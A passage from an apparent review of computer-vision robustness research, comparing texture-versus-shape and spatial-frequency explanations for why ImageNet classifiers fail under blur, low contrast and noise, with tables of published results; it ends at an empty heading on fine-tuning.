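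The instructions also rank repair methods by mCE, which gives researchers a reason to optimise for it. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, warn that optimising a measure of a goal such as robustness can harm accuracy on the main task or other goals. The ranking also lists clean error, so readers can see whether a method makes the classifier less accurate on uncorrupted images. For example, training on images with altered textures lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3 but raised its clean error from 23.9% to 25.4%. The ranking cannot show whether a method would also help with a corruption outside the set, such as colour inversion.

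## Texture or shape: two experiments on what the networks use

Dodge and Karam suspected that networks fail on blurred images because blur removes texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked more broadly whether networks classify objects by texture or by shape. They made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 usually classified these by texture, while people almost always classified them by shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead weakened one cue at a time and concluded that ResNet-50 depends mostly on local shape. The two results are compatible, but neither fully explains the failures under blur.

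### How to make a cue-conflict image

Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern, such as fur, whose statistics are the same throughout a region. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its outline.

The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture images, covering the same 16 categories as the contrast experiments. The texture image for an animal might be a close-up of its skin. Objects such as bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture images show many of them side by side. The researchers replaced any image that AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50 got wrong, so all four networks labelled every image in the final set correctly.

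They then merged pairs of images by style transfer, a technique that Leon Gatys and colleagues introduced in 2016. It uses the filter outputs of a trained network. If Fᵢ(p) is the output of filter i at position p, the sum

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p)Fⱼ(p)

records how strongly filters i and j respond in the same places, but not where those places are. Style transfer adjusts the pixels of a picture until these sums match those of the texture image, while keeping the filter outputs at each position close to those of the object photograph. The result is a cue-conflict image, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave that picture a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

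The researchers made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of these images the shape and texture belong to the same category, so the analysis excludes them.

### The choices of people and networks

Ten people saw the images under the same laboratory procedure as in the contrast experiments. Their instructions were to click on the category they saw, and that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then calculated the share of shape answers:

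shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise, so the percentages cover only part of the answers.

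Changing the instructions had little effect on people. Another group, told to ignore the shape and name the texture, still gave a substantial share of shape answers. In another control, the researchers cut texture photographs to the outline of a different object and left the background white. People again favoured shape, and the networks' preference for texture weakened.

### Training on stylised photographs

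Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the preference comes from ImageNet, because local texture may be enough to tell its classes apart. To test this, they made a version of the dataset called Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. The outlines mostly survive, but the texture no longer helps identify the class.

They used a faster form of style transfer for this, which changes only the mean and standard deviation of each filter's output. If F is the output for the photograph, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the painting's output has mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, the new output is

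F′ = σₛ(F − μ)/σ + μₛ

A second network turns the new outputs back into a picture. The formula resembles batch normalisation, except that the scale and shift come from a painting.

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had a top-5 accuracy of 92.9% on photographs of that kind but only 16.4% on stylised ones. After training on stylised photographs, it reached 79.0% on stylised ones and 82.6% on ordinary ones. To check that texture alone is not enough to classify stylised photographs, the researchers also tested a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels. It reached 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised ones.

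Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape share from 22% to 81%, so the network's design does not prevent it from using shape. The table gives its clean accuracy and its corruption errors on ImageNet-C.

| Training images | Clean top-1 accuracy | mCE | Contrast | Defocus | Frosted glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 76.7 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 88.6 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
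| Stylised | 60.2% | 77.3 | 63.6 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 90.9 |
| Both | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.4 | 69.6 | 81.9 | 69.4 | 80.5 |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 73.8 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 79.7 |

Training on both kinds of image lowered the error for 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except zoom blur and brightness. Further training on ordinary photographs raised clean accuracy slightly above the standard network's, but undid more than half of the improvement in mCE.

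### Does texture explain the failures under blur?

If a network recognises a cat mainly by its fur and largely ignores its outline, that would explain why a small blur changes the label. It would do little to explain the effects of low contrast, which weakens texture and outline equally, or of inversion, which reverses the edges in both.

If this account is right, a network that prefers shape should also cope better with blur. The jointly trained network did better than the standard one on three of the four scored blurs. But the network trained only on stylised photographs, which had a measured shape preference of 81%, did much worse than the standard network under defocus (88.8 against 74.7) and zoom blur.

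Part of the reason is that it makes more errors on ordinary photographs in general. But by the same calculation as in the previous section, it keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy under defocus, about 45% compared with 51% for the standard network. Under low contrast, it keeps about 76%, compared with 52%. So the switch to shape came with a large gain under low contrast, which the texture account does not cover, and a loss under defocus, which that account was supposed to explain.

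Geirhos and colleagues saw the weakness under blur in their own tests too. They suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges, which blur also removes. The gain under low contrast may have a simpler cause than shape, because replacing the means and standard deviations of the filter outputs probably varies the contrast of the training images and so trains the network on different contrast levels.

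### Objections to cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the 2018 experiment. One is that the texture images contain more than texture. A picture of many chairs also contains the chairs' contours and colours, and style transfer carries some of this into the merged image. A network that labels the merged image "chair" may be responding to pieces of chair legs.

They also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it, so a network that adds up evidence from all positions receives more evidence for the texture. The control with white backgrounds confined the texture to the object, and the networks' preference for texture weakened, as it should if the objection is correct. However, Geirhos and colleagues caution that the cut-out images separate shape from texture less cleanly.

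The last objection is that the people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to match shapes. The people who tried to name the texture but still often named the shape used the same kind of screen, so their results do not rule this out.

### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when a cue becomes weaker, a method they call feature suppression. They altered ordinary photographs in four ways:

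- **Global shape:** cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces, each about 75 pixels wide.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter.
- **Colour:** convert the picture to greyscale.

A bilateral filter is a blur that spares strong edges. It replaces the value x at position p with

$$x'_p=\frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q \exp\left(-\frac{|p-q|^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{(x_p-x_q)^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)x_q$$

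where q runs over the neighbouring pixels and $W_p$ is the sum of the weights. The first exponential gives less weight to distant pixels, as in Gaussian blur. The second gives less weight to pixels with very different values. A pixel on one side of a strong edge therefore takes little from the other side, while the filter averages away the small variations in fur or grass.

The test used 800 photographs, 50 from each of the 16 categories. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second. They chose from an alphabetical grid of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The researchers counted a network's answer as correct only if the total probability it gave the correct category exceeded 0.5.

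The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered photographs divided by accuracy on the originals. The last column gives accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Greyscale | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | nearly 100% | 97% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% | 93% |
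| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% | 86% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% | 94% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture, but lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy when small pieces of the image were shuffled. This is hard to reconcile with recognising objects by texture alone, because shuffling leaves the texture inside each piece intact.

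Training made a large difference. The retrained ResNet-50 has the same design as the standard one, but its developers trained it for longer and with many more alterations of the training images. It kept 62% of its accuracy under local-shape suppression, about the same as ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. CLIP came closest to people. It is a transformer, a design without the usual stack of convolutional layers, and it learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. Because it differs from the other networks in several ways, its result cannot show which difference matters.

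Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias to the ImageNet training data, and their stylised training showed that the same network design could rely more on shape. Burgert and colleagues present their findings as evidence against an inherent texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had not claimed that the bias was inherent. Both groups therefore hold that what a network uses depends on its training. Burgert and colleagues add that it also depends on the subject of the images, since ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs.

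### How cleanly the alterations separate the cues

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no alteration removes one cue completely and leaves the others untouched. They scored texture by fine variation in brightness, and shape by how closely the edges matched those of the original photograph. A bilateral filter almost identical to the one in the experiment left 52% of the texture score and 80% of the shape score. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left all of the texture score but 18% of the shape score. The experiment therefore compares a moderate loss of texture with a severe loss of shape. The shape score may exaggerate this difference, since it counts an edge as lost even if the edge has only moved.

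Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. To measure the effect of these edges, the researchers copied the grid lines onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with shuffled pieces. With a 4 × 4 grid, it scored 0.81 and 0.55. The lines alone therefore account for between two-fifths and half of the loss. Some of that share may still come from lost shape, because the lines interrupt the object's contours.

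The artificial edges may also favour some training methods. The retrained ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt were both trained with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another, so they had already seen objects next to abrupt straight borders. The four convolutional networks whose published training settings include CutMix kept between 44% and 65% of their accuracy under local-shape suppression, compared with between 22% and 42% for the four trained without it. These networks differ in other ways too, but Burgert and colleagues warn that an overlap between training and test alterations may affect the results.

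The results also depend on the choice of photographs. For most categories, the researchers picked the validation images that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and they added some by hand where there were too few. Such images are probably clearer than average. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% under texture suppression, compared with 80% on the selected images, and 24% under local-shape suppression. Suppressing local shape still reduced accuracy more than suppressing texture, and this was true for 88% of the classes. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, stone wall and spider's web, which all have distinctive repeating patterns.

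The 0.5 threshold had a smaller effect. When the researchers took the highest-scoring category instead, the standard ResNet-50's figure for local shape rose from 28% to 36%.

### Preference and dependence

Cue-conflict images measure which cue a network relies on when two cues indicate different classes. Feature suppression measures how well it classifies images when one cue is weakened and the others still indicate the correct class. A network can rely more on texture when the cues conflict and still recognise an object by its shape when the texture is weakened.

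An invented example shows how one network could produce both results. Suppose it scores each class by adding 0.55 times the texture evidence to 0.45 times the shape evidence, where each kind of evidence runs from 0 to 1. On a cue-conflict image, the texture's class scores 0.55 and the shape's class scores 0.45, so the network chooses the texture. Now suppose it needs a score of 0.7 to recognise an object in an altered photograph.

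| Photograph | Texture evidence | Shape evidence | Score of the correct class | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| Texture weakened | 0.52 | 1 | 0.74 | yes |
| Shape severely weakened | 1 | 0.18 | 0.63 | no |
| Shape weakened as much as texture | 1 | 0.52 | 0.78 | yes |

The middle two rows use the amounts of texture and shape left in the measurements above. The network appears to depend on shape, although it gives more weight to texture. When each is weakened by the same amount, as in the last row, losing texture does slightly more harm. The example shows that neither result rules out the other. It does not show that ResNet-50 works this way, and real networks do not add evidence so simply.

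There is also less disagreement about global shape than the two titles suggest. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine large pieces changed places, which fits the claim by Geirhos and colleagues that the network makes little use of an object's global shape. But people kept 97%, so pieces 75 pixels wide must often contain enough of the object to identify it. The remaining dispute is whether the local evidence the network uses is better described as texture or as small pieces of shape.

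Whether a network uses texture or shape matters less for blur than it might seem, because Gaussian blur weakens both. In the same measurements, a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels left 35% of the texture score and 66% of the shape score. A network that depends on fine contours would fail under blur, as would one that depends on a texture such as fur.

### Whether a preference for shape makes networks more robust

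Stylised training raised both the shape share and robustness to most corruptions, but this does not show that one caused the other. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested for a causal link by using training images that raise the preference for shape without the variety of painting styles. These were edge drawings, in which a separate network traces the contours of a photograph in black and white.

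Most of the tests used ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. Each network trained first on one kind of altered image, then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All the networks scored about 87% on clean images. The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images and the average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corruptions |
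|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge drawings | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge drawings | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge drawings, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Blends of photographs and stylised edge drawings | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training on edge drawings produced more shape answers than training on stylised photographs, but accuracy on corrupted images was slightly lower than with no altered images. The blends gave the highest accuracy with relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness and that the preference for shape is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as those taken from paintings. In a test with 200 classes, the network with the strongest preference for shape again did worse than the one trained on stylised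 photographs, scoring 47.7% against 52.4%.

The network trained on edge drawings gave three times as many shape answers as the ordinary network, but in their Gaussian blur test it scored 44.5%, compared with the ordinary network's 43.0%. This is strong evidence against the idea that any shift from texture to shape protects a network from blur. It doesn't settle whether a preference for coarse shape would help, because edge drawings consist of the thin, sharp lines that blur removes.

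Mummadi and colleagues also asked whether the ordinary network lacks robust features or just makes little use of them. They kept its filters fixed and retrained only the scale γ and shift β in its normalisation layers, using blurred images. Accuracy under Gaussian blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining the same parameters on stylised photographs raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 images. The filters had evidently learned to detect much of what was needed, but the network made too little use of it. The experiment is not a fair test of robustness, because the training included the corruption under test.

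Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, looked for a general relationship between shape share and accuracy across 48 ResNet-50s. The networks had the same design and learned only from ImageNet images, so they differed only in how they were trained. The researchers ranked them by shape share and by accuracy on several groups of tests, then measured how closely the rankings agreed.

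Networks with a higher shape share were consistently less accurate on ordinary photographs. Among networks not trained on adversarial images, those with a higher shape share recognised drawings, cartoons and similar pictures better, but were not more robust to corruptions. Among the adversarially trained networks, accuracy rose and then fell as the shape share increased. These are correlations, and the robustness score combines blur with many other corruptions and a set of naturally difficult photographs, so a benefit limited to blur could go unnoticed. The shape share is measured on cue-conflict images, so any flaw in those images would also affect this study.

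One comparison among the 48 does concern the loss of fine detail. Gavrikov and Keuper filtered the test photographs at four strengths, leaving only the coarser patterns. The network trained on stylised photographs, which had a shape share of 81%, kept an average of 56% of its clean accuracy, while the standard network, with a shape share of 21%, kept 63%.

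## Spatial frequency: which detail the networks depend on

Fine and coarse detail in a photograph can be separated exactly with mathematics, whereas texture and shape are hard to separate. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed that how much a corruption harms a network depends on whether it alters the kind of detail, fine or coarse, that the network uses. This explanation works well for noise and several kinds of blur, but it is less reliable for fog and low contrast and does not cover negatives.

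### A photograph as a sum of stripes

Any greyscale photograph is the sum of its average brightness and many striped patterns, in which brightness rises and falls like a wave. The patterns differ in direction, strength, position and spatial frequency, which is the number of times the stripes repeat across the image. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, stripes that repeat every 32 pixels have a frequency of 7 cycles per image. The finest possible stripes alternate from one pixel to the next and have a frequency of 112.

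The two-dimensional Fourier transform finds these patterns. For an image of N × N pixels, where x(p, q) is the value p pixels across and q pixels down, it is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{p,q}x(p,q)\,e^{-2\pi i(up+vq)/N}$$

The transform gives a complex number, F(u, v), for each pattern of stripes that repeats u times across the image and v times down it. The number's magnitude gives the strength of the stripes, and its angle gives their position. F(0, 0) is the sum of all the pixel values, so it is proportional to their average. A colour photograph has one transform per channel.

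For example, a row of four pixels with values 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 is the sum of an average of 0.5, a coarse wave (0.2, 0, −0.2, 0) and a fine wave (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). The table shows how each alteration affects the waves. The blur uses weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and treats the last pixel as a neighbour of the first.

| Version | Pixel row | Average | Coarse wave | Fine wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
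| Original | 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Blur | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Contrast factor 0.3 | 0.59, 0.47, 0.47, 0.47 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Inversion | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Blur removes the fine wave and halves the coarse one. Lowering the contrast multiplies both waves by 0.3 and does not change the average. Inversion keeps the strength of each wave but swaps its light and dark parts.

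### Classifying filtered photographs

Yin and colleagues used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a Wide ResNet, a variant with more filters per layer, for CIFAR-10. They first trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% on low-pass images, which keep only coarse patterns and look to a person like blobs of colour. It reached 50% on high-pass images, which keep only fine patterns and look almost blank until their contrast is increased.

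The experiment shows that fine detail alone is enough to classify many photographs. But each of these networks was trained on filtered images, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may not use fine detail in the same way.

One ResNet-50 was trained and tested with a milder, built-in low-pass filter. The filter removed all stripes repeating more than 22 times across or down the image (at least every 10 pixels or so), which includes most fur. The network still classified 70.8% of clean photographs correctly, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary version.

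### Mapping errors by frequency

To find out which frequencies disturb a network, Yin and colleagues added one striped pattern at a time to the test photographs:

x′ = x + rvU

U is the pattern, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1. The number v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. A map shows the error rate for each pattern in its own cell, with the coarsest patterns at the centre.

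The ImageNet tests used v = 15.7, which changes each pixel by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and covered the whole validation set for every pattern. The ordinary ResNet-50 made many errors for all but the coarsest patterns, and some patterns reduced its accuracy to below 30%. At v = 24, or about 0.15 per pixel, certain patterns reduced its accuracy to below 10%, although the objects remained recognisable. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a similar map.

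A high error rate on this map means that added stripes at that frequency disrupt the network. It does not prove that the network needs the photograph's own detail at that frequency, because the stripes could also activate filters that normally contribute little to the decision.

The researchers then mapped networks trained on images with added Gaussian noise of varying strength, and networks trained on adversarial images. They tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 only. Both methods greatly reduced errors for fine patterns but slightly increased them for the coarsest. When the researchers added random noise restricted to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made fewer than half as many errors as either the noise-trained or the adversarially trained network.

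### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

To measure which frequencies each corruption changes, Yin and colleagues subtracted the original image from the corrupted one and took the Fourier transform of the difference. They used CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark with 32-pixel images. Noise changes all frequencies about equally, so it has a larger share of fine patterns than photographs, which contain mostly coarse ones. Many of the blurs mainly change fine patterns, while fog and low contrast mainly change coarse ones.

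If training with noise makes a network depend on coarse detail, it should raise accuracy under noise and blur but lower it under fog and low contrast. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severity levels.

| Images | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, noise training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, noise training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 74% | 96% | 94% | 87% |
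| Shot noise | 43% | 68% | 68% | 92% | 83% |
| Gaussian blur | – | – | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Defocus | 50% | 53% | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Frosted glass | 42% | 52% | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| Motion blur | – | – | 81% | 77% | 80% |
| Zoom blur | 37% | 37% | 80% | 82% | 83% |
| Fog | 57% | 47% | 90% | 72% | 73% |
| Contrast | 44% | 36% | 82% | 57% | 77% |

The ImageNet figures for ordinary training are higher than those in the section on ImageNet-C, probably in part because Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory instead of using the saved JPEG files.

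Noise training raised accuracy under shot noise by about 25 points on both datasets. Among the blurs, it raised accuracy a lot under frosted glass, changed it little under defocus and zoom, and lowered it slightly under motion blur. Accuracy clearly fell under fog and low contrast, as predicted.

Adversarial training also helped under noise and hurt under fog. Its effect under low contrast is less clear. It lowered accuracy on low-contrast images from 82% to 77%, but it lowered clean accuracy by more, so the adversarially trained network kept 88% of its clean accuracy while the ordinary one kept 85%. Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier CIFAR-10 experiment by Nicolas Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%. The harm may appear mainly when contrast is very low.

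### Why a gain can bring a loss

Suppose the coarse patterns in a photograph have a strength of 10, the fine ones have a strength of 1, and training noise adds random patterns of strength 2 at every frequency. The noise hides the fine patterns but not the coarse ones, so a network trained on such images makes fewer errors if it ignores fine detail. It then handles noise better, as well as blurs that remove only the detail it ignores. But when fog disturbs the coarse patterns, the network is less able to use fine detail instead.

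Yin and colleagues tested this more directly by training ResNet-50s with a filter applied to the input images. They trained one with a high-pass filter, in addition to the low-pass network described above.

| Images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76% | 71% | 75% |
| Shot noise | 43% | 49% | 38% |
| Defocus | 50% | 58% | 44% |
| Frosted glass | 42% | 60% | 35% |
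| Fog | 57% | 40% | 65% |
| Contrast | 44% | 35% | 49% |

All five corruptions fit the prediction. The low-pass results are stronger evidence than the high-pass results, because the high-pass filter was very mild. As the paper defines it, the filter removed only the average colour and any exactly horizontal or vertical stripes. Removing the average colour cancels the uniform offset that ImageNet-C's contrast corruption leaves in the network's input, and part of the haze from fog. The gains from high-pass filtering could therefore have little to do with fine detail.

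### Where the explanation fails

Training a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog can make it worse at classifying foggy images. Yin and colleagues made such "fog noise" by matching the average strength of the fog corruption at every frequency, and used it to train a CIFAR-10 network. The network became more robust to coarse patterns, but its accuracy on the strongest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that networks can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse detail, because photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns. Another likely reason is that the fog corruption also reduces the photograph's own contrast, while added noise does not.

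Lowering contrast weakens every pattern in a photograph by the same factor, so a network that uses coarse detail loses no more of its evidence than one that uses fine detail. The difference between a normal and a low-contrast photograph is mostly coarse only because the photograph itself is mostly coarse. Noise training may instead do harm at low contrast because it rewards a network for treating weak patterns as noise.

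Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, separated a preference for coarse detail from the other effects of noise and adversarial training. They calculated how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's error, then took the Fourier transform of the result. If F now stands for this transform, the network's sensitivity to frequency k is the share

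$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|F(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|F(u,v)|^2}$$

where r(u, v) is the distance from the average level at the centre of the map, rounded to a whole number. Adding some of these shares to the training error penalises sensitivity to the corresponding frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them at severity 2.

| Training | Clean | Defocus | Frosted glass | Fog | Contrast |
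|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Penalty on medium and high frequencies | 83.8% | 71.5% | 77.6% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Reward for using all frequencies | 88.5% | 65.8% | 74.3% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 38.8% | 55.4% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 58.4% | 65.5% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The penalty on finer detail improved accuracy under blur, as the frequency account predicts, but it also slightly improved accuracy under fog and low contrast, where the account predicts a loss. At half the strength, the penalty changed accuracy under fog and low contrast by less than two points, whereas adversarial training made both far worse. Reliance on coarse detail therefore cannot fully explain why adversarially trained networks fail under fog and low contrast. Noise training lowered accuracy under defocus blur by 20 points, so whether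 it helps under blur depends on the data or the training settings.

The account does not cover colour inversion, which changes F(u, v) to −F(u, v) for every pattern except the average. The stripes shift by half a cycle but their strengths stay the same, so comparing strengths cannot distinguish a photograph from its negative. Measuring the difference between the photograph and the altered image does not help either. If m is the photograph's average, the difference is (a − 1)(x − m) for a contrast factor a, and −2(x − m) plus a constant for inversion. Apart from the constant, both differences have the same balance of coarse and fine patterns as the photograph.

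### Differences between networks and datasets

Krishnamachari and colleagues also tested ordinary pretrained networks and found that those trained on ImageNet were most sensitive to medium frequencies, those trained on CIFAR-10 to high ones, and those trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, to low ones. A result from CIFAR-10, such as the effect of adversarial training in Yin and colleagues' study, may therefore not apply to ImageNet. The images themselves may partly explain why sensitivity differs between datasets. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022), in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, argue from theory and experiments that convolutional networks are sensitive to low frequencies because natural images contain mostly low and medium ones.

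The frequencies a network depends on also vary with its design. Among the ImageNet networks, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to medium and high ones. InceptionV3 was also the most robust to low contrast in the tests by Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner. This is further evidence against the idea that depending on coarse detail makes a network vulnerable to low contrast, although the two studies may have used different pretrained versions of InceptionV3.

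Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, looked for the frequencies a network needs. They multiplied each Fourier value by an adjustable number and made these numbers as small as possible without changing the network's error. The networks were small VGGs trained on greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes. Adversarial training and training on rescaled images shifted the essential frequencies downwards, while training on rotated images shifted them upwards. Very few frequencies were essential for any single photograph. An image made only of these looked like an unrecognisable texture, but the network still classified it correctly. When they were removed, a person could still easily recognise the object, but the network's accuracy fell by about 45%.

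Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s and found no meaningful overall relationship between the share of accuracy a network kept on images with only coarse detail and its robustness to corruptions. The relationship was moderately positive for networks without adversarial training and negative for those with it. Networks that could classify some images from fine detail alone tended to be more robust, although even the best classified only 9% of these images correctly on average.

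### The frequencies that people use

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, compared 14 people with 76 networks on the 16-category task. They reduced greyscale photographs to 20% contrast and added noise restricted to one of seven frequency bands. For each band, they found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%. Noise reduced people's accuracy only within a band about one octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image (an octave is a doubling of frequency). The networks' bands were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide, so noise that people could ignore still caused the networks to make errors. Adversarial training widened the networks' bands.

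The band of detail that people normally use does not explain why they cope with blur. On a 224-pixel image, the blur that changed the classifier's label from Persian cat to "toy poodle" leaves 29% of the contrast at 28 cycles and less than 1% at 56. This removes most of the human band, yet people can still recognise the cat, so they must be able to switch to coarser detail when finer detail is missing. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise to a band and filtering the band out give different results in people.

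In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether using the human band makes a network more robust. They first examined networks trained to match brain activity recorded while people looked at pictures, along with several control networks. Across these networks, sensitivity to the human band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness to adversarial attacks. They then trained new networks to prefer that band by scrambling the positions of all other stripes in 30% or 50% of the training images. Despite the correlation, this made the networks less robust to attacks. A preference for low frequencies improved robustness only modestly. The study did not test blur, fog or low contrast.

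Fine detail also matters to models trained on images from the web. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large CLIP model, without retraining it, on the 17 sets of altered images from the 2021 comparison with people, after applying a Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels. The blur lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%, which matches the human average, and raised the share of shape answers on cue-conflict images from 60% to 96%. The model's errors also became more like people's. Its agreement score with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and two people average 0.43. Wolff and colleagues suggest that the blur imitates human vision, which takes in little fine detail when an image is shown for a fifth of a second, as it was in the comparison. The unblurred model was more accurate than people partly because it could use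 detail that they had no time to see.

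## Training on altered images and updating normalisation statistics

A classifier that fails on blurred or faded photographs can be trained on them. This works very well for the alteration used in training, but often poorly for others. Researchers have therefore looked for training methods that also help with alterations not seen in training, and for ways to adjust a trained network to the images it receives.

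### Networks trained on a single distortion

After comparing people with pretrained networks, Geirhos and colleagues trained nine ResNet-50 networks from scratch on 16-class ImageNet, which has about a fifth as many images as the full training set. They trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on one kind of image: colour, greyscale, low-contrast, blurred, high-pass filtered, rotated, or altered by phase noise, uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise. The strength of the distortion varied at random from image to image, over the same levels as in the test.

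The networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on. The comparison favours the networks, because people had only about ten minutes of practice. But it shows that the ResNet-50 design can handle strong blur and very low contrast when trained on them.

Training on one distortion rarely helped a network recognise images with other distortions. Compared with the network trained on colour photographs, a network trained on one distortion was slightly more accurate on a few others and less accurate on some. Transfer failed most clearly between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either was close to guessing on the other.

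Adding more distortions to the training set did not make networks robust to a noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks for 200 epochs on eight of the nine kinds of image, leaving out one of the two noises. Both reached high accuracy on all eight kinds, but not on the missing noise.

| Training images | Accuracy on the noise tested |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 6.25% |
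| Eight other kinds, including the other noise | 11–14% |
| The noise tested | above 70% |

One possible reason is that the two noises need different remedies, and learning one does not teach a network the other. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels all have the value 0.5, and salt-and-pepper noise turns two of them white (value 1). The middle value of the nine is still 0.5, so ignoring extreme pixels recovers the original, while averaging gives 0.61. Uniform noise changes nearly every pixel a little, so averaging works well. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation.

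### Fine-tuning on blur and noise

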